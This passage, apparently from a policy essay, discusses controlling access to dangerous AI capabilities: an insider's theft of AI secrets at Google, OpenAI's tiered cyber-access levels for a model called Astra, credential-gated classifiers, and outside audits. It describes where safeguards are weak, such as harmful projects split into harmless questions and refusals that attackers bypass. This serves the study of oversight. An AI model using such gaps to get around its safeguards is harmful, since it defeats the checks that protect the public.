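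OpenAI has also compartmentalized ideas. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that staff working on a model code-named Strawberry had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared areas of the office. Conjecture's secret projects work in much the same way, but OpenAI has far more employees, so a much larger share of them don't need the information.

### A theft that the logs had recorded

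Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents about its AI computing systems, according to SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that a San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

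According to the 2024 indictment, Ding began uploading files from Google's network to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for a year without anyone stopping him. In December 2023, Google noticed him uploading more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he only wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. The investigator had him sign a statement that he had deleted the material, and he kept his access.

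Later that month, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as the head of his own start-up at an investors' conference in Beijing. It then suspended his access, searched his network activity logs and found the earlier uploads. Security staff also checked camera footage and found that another employee had been scanning Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China.

Google had recorded the thefts but did not look at the records until outside news prompted it to, much as the FBI had ignored the logs of Robert Hanssen's searches. Google missed another chance at the December interview, when an investigator who had just seen one unexplained upload could have searched for others before accepting Ding's explanation. Outgoing data limits designed to protect model weights would not have helped, because 2,000 pages of plain text come to only about six megabytes.

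The penalty may not deter many others. Each count of trade-secret theft carried up to ten years in prison, Tucker (2024) reported in *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* when prosecutors brought the first four. On 1 September 2026 the judge sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

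### Who gets Astra's full cyber capabilities

On the day of Ding's sentencing, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber security in its safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Security teams want this ability so they can repair flaws before criminals find them.

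OpenAI released Astra to paying customers with safeguards that block advanced cyber work, and gave a small group of testers full use of its cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the companies, so outsiders cannot judge whether it chose them well.

The company planned to widen access through Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI described these levels of access on its help page:

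| Access | Who can get it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Normal safeguards on every model |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, but normally not on Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, with few exceptions | Fewer refusals on Astra, and use of a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval | The newest specialised cyber model |

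Blue users get fewer refusals from Astra only if their organisation also has Red approval. In September, OpenAI said more defenders would get Astra's advanced abilities through Blue, so access has widened less than that plan suggested.

Red access permits far more advanced cyber work than Blue access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that, in an internal test, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access complied with 2 per cent of requests for such work, while GPT-5.6 Cyber complied with 95 per cent. A mistaken Red approval could therefore do far more damage than a mistaken Blue one.

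Some observers doubt that the restrictions achieve much. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* points out that in November, two weeks after limiting GPT-6 Cyber to vetted teams, OpenAI began selling GPT-6.2, which has comparable cyber capabilities, to the public. It concludes that banks must assume attackers now have the same tools as defenders. That goes too far, because GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for everyone without Red access. But the model still has the capability, so restricting public use of it depends on how well those safeguards work. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that the new models were at first less resistant to attempts to bypass their refusals, which led the company to adjust them.

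In 2026, Anthropic released one model with two sets of safeguards, under the names Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This costs less than training two models, but it leaves the restricted abilities in the weights behind both products, so a thief who copied either set of weights would get all of those abilities.

In biology, companies have mostly relied on blocking dangerous answers. In 2025, Anthropic introduced classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block a narrow class of harmful information. The same year, OpenAI announced a programme to give vetted researchers in biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version of GPT-5.

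### What approved users must prove

Individuals who want Daybreak access must pass a government ID check and further identity checks by the company Persona. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also considers other signs of trustworthiness, such as the state of the applicant's device. Since 1 September 2026, individuals have also needed a physical security key to log in, so a thief who learns an approved user's password cannot use the account without the key.

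Organisations may have to describe their security expertise, the defensive work they plan and the part of their OpenAI account where they will do it. Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass access on to their own customers. GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from approved network addresses.

Even after approval, the extra access stays off by default until an administrator at the customer's organisation turns it on for particular people or projects. This applies the need-to-know principle within the organisation, but it also means OpenAI has to trust that administrator.

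OpenAI monitors how approved customers use the models, although its help page does not specify which records it keeps or for how long. Some business customers arrange for OpenAI not to retain their data. Daybreak approval does not include this arrangement, and customers who use GPT-6 Cyber under a no-retention arrangement must set up a separate form of safety processing.

OpenAI can end access without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. An individual who has no security key returns to standard access and can still use ChatGPT. OpenAI could also return an account to standard access while it investigates unusual activity, which is roughly what Jack Teixeira's supervisors should have done with his access. The help page describes no way for people to reply if OpenAI turns them down, whereas the IBBIS scheme gives them one.

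### Matching users to categories of content

Daybreak determines how much cyber help a customer gets. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes a finer-grained system that could apply to any hazardous subject. He starts with questions that a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner could ask in the same words. A system that relies only on the words has to treat both people alike. Users can describe their jobs and intentions, but a malicious user will lie, and the model is no better placed to detect the lie than the human judges in the studies that Bond and DePaulo pooled.

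Under Wybitul's proposal, experts would divide a subject into categories by risk, and the company would decide what users must prove to get answers in each. In his example from biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, laboratory protocols of moderate risk require an identity check, and the riskiest category requires a biosafety certificate. The system then works like this:

1. The model starts to produce an answer.
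2. A classifier decides which category the answer belongs to.
3. If the category is restricted, the system looks up whether the user has the necessary credentials.
4. A user with the credentials gets the answer. Anyone else gets a refusal that explains what to prove, or, if the classifier is unsure, perhaps an answer with extra logging and a safety review.

Wybitul estimates that an identity check would cost less than $2 per user. He expects it mainly to deter misuse and help investigators afterwards. It would not show that the user is harmless. A biosafety certificate is better evidence because an institution or government has already examined the holder, although it proves only that the holder is competent, not that they have good intentions.

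He describes three ways to build the classifier. A company could train separate models and keep the restricted knowledge out of the public one, but it might then have to maintain dozens. It could confine each kind of dangerous knowledge to a separate module within one model and detect when that module switches on, but nobody has shown that this works. Or it could use a separate program to check answers, as companies already do. That program is often less capable than the model it checks, because a more capable one would be slower and keep customers waiting.

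The proposal is easiest to justify for requests that companies now refuse from everyone. Offering verification only for those requests would give honest users a way to get answers without taking away anything users already had. Safety would suffer only if dishonest users could pass the checks. Restricting answers that are now freely available is harder to justify, because it inconveniences people who have done nothing wrong. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85 per cent of all queries. That share is small, but the requirement would affect many of the biologists and doctors who benefit most from the answers.

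### Dangerous tasks made of harmless parts

A dangerous project can consist of many questions that are each harmless. A system that evaluates each question separately may refuse the project as a whole but answer all of its parts. Wybitul proposes restricting the ambiguous parts by default, so that only people with genuine credentials could get them.

Restricting part of the knowledge needed for a harmful task works only if at least one necessary part is rare in ordinary work. Suppose a task needs five pieces of knowledge. If students use four of them every day but only a few specialists need the fifth, restricting the fifth protects against the whole task while obstructing few people. If students need all five, any single restriction that helps will also obstruct thousands of honest people. The Chemical Weapons Convention is somewhat encouraging because it lists ingredients as well as finished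 weapons. Wybitul acknowledges that subjects other than chemistry may not divide so neatly.

A company can also look at the sequence of questions instead of each one alone. OpenAI reports that it improved Astra's safeguards for tracking a user across several conversations, and that it gives its monitoring systems more context for accounts it considers high-risk. Verified identity makes this easier because it links requests to a person, but it also requires the company to keep and connect more of what people ask.

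### A logged query and a released document

Hosting a model gives its developer control that a paper's author never has. The table compares a hosted model with a published document and with a document that a scheme such as IBBIS sends only to approved applicants.

| | Published document | Document sent to approved applicants | Query to a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the holder can record | Little about who reads it | Who received it | Who asked what, and the answer |
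| What the recipient keeps | Everything | Everything | The answers received so far |
| What ending access achieves | Nothing | Prevents new copies from the holder | Prevents further answers |

If an approved customer misuses a model for three days at 20 requests a day before losing access, they will have received 60 answers. Someone who had downloaded the weights could continue indefinitely. However, even one of those 60 answers may be enough to cause harm, and the company cannot take it back. A model can also explain a difficult step and answer follow-up questions, so brief access may teach a novice more than a document would.

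The harm a leaked answer can do depends on the subject. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla, its maker, began releasing fixes. Once users install a fix, an attacker can no longer exploit the flaw on their computers, so giving defenders access first is valuable even if the restriction lasts only a few months. Nobody can fix a human body in the same way, so an answer that helps someone make a disease more dangerous could remain useful for decades.

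People also need to review the logs, which is easier when access is restricted. Wybitul cites an estimate that one company's classifiers wrongly refuse about 0.5 per cent of queries. At that rate, a service with a billion queries a day would produce five million false alarms a day, far too many for people to examine. A restricted programme with 100,000 queries a day would produce 500 a day, which a small team could review. Its customers are also allowed to do more dangerous things, so each alarm is more likely to matter.

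### Privacy and unequal access

A company that verifies its users and logs their questions knows a great deal about them. Wybitul warns of surveillance and leaks, and recommends systems that summarise how people use a model without exposing individual conversations. The danger is greater for the customers with the most access. A security team's requests may describe unpatched flaws, so anyone who stole a year of Daybreak logs might get a guide to breaking into critical systems. OpenAI would have to guard those logs almost as carefully as its weights. Deleting them sooner would reduce the loss, but investigators may need records from more than a year earlier, as Ding's case shows.

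Certificates also exclude people who live where no authority issues them. Wybitul suggests that companies approve these applicants individually, which brings back the personal judgement that certificates were supposed to replace. In cyber security, individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red, although volunteers maintain much widely used software. A company may find it easier to hold an organisation responsible for misuse, but the organisation's employees could still misuse the model. OpenAI could help volunteers without giving them access by running the model on their software and reporting the flaws to them. It says it already works with open-source developers to disclose and repair vulnerabilities.

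Honest customers without special access get more refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cyber security.

### Companies that review themselves

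OpenAI judges how dangerous its models are, decides which safeguards are sufficient and who gets access, and profits from the result. Fortune reports that the company regards defensive cyber security sales as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI tells customers that a contract or purchase does not guarantee Daybreak approval, but nobody outside the company can easily check how it treats a large customer with a weak application.

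According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), each new stage of a model's development requires a safety review. An internal advisory group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Through this process, OpenAI has paused training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which cost it money. This is evidence that its reviewers do not approve everything, but it does not show how they decide closer cases, when the danger is less obvious and a competitor is about to release something similar.

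Anthropic moved a little further towards outside review in April 2026, when it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of its investors, to request external review of the company's risk reports. The trust can also approve the choice of reviewers. In June, Anthropic (2026) called for governments to require outside evaluators and hold developers accountable. California already requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic's framework describes how it protects model weights. The law does not require an outside audit to confirm that the protections work.

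The difference matters because organisations can be wrong about their own controls, as the NSA was about some of the repairs it reported to Congress after Snowden's leak. An auditor could check an AI company's controls without reading its research. They could test whether one employee acting alone can open the weights, whether people who have changed jobs have lost their old permissions, and how quickly staff respond to a suspicious upload. They could also review a random sample of Daybreak approvals and refusals to see whether OpenAI applies its criteria consistently. The auditor would learn where the company's defences were weakest, so the findings would need access controls as well.
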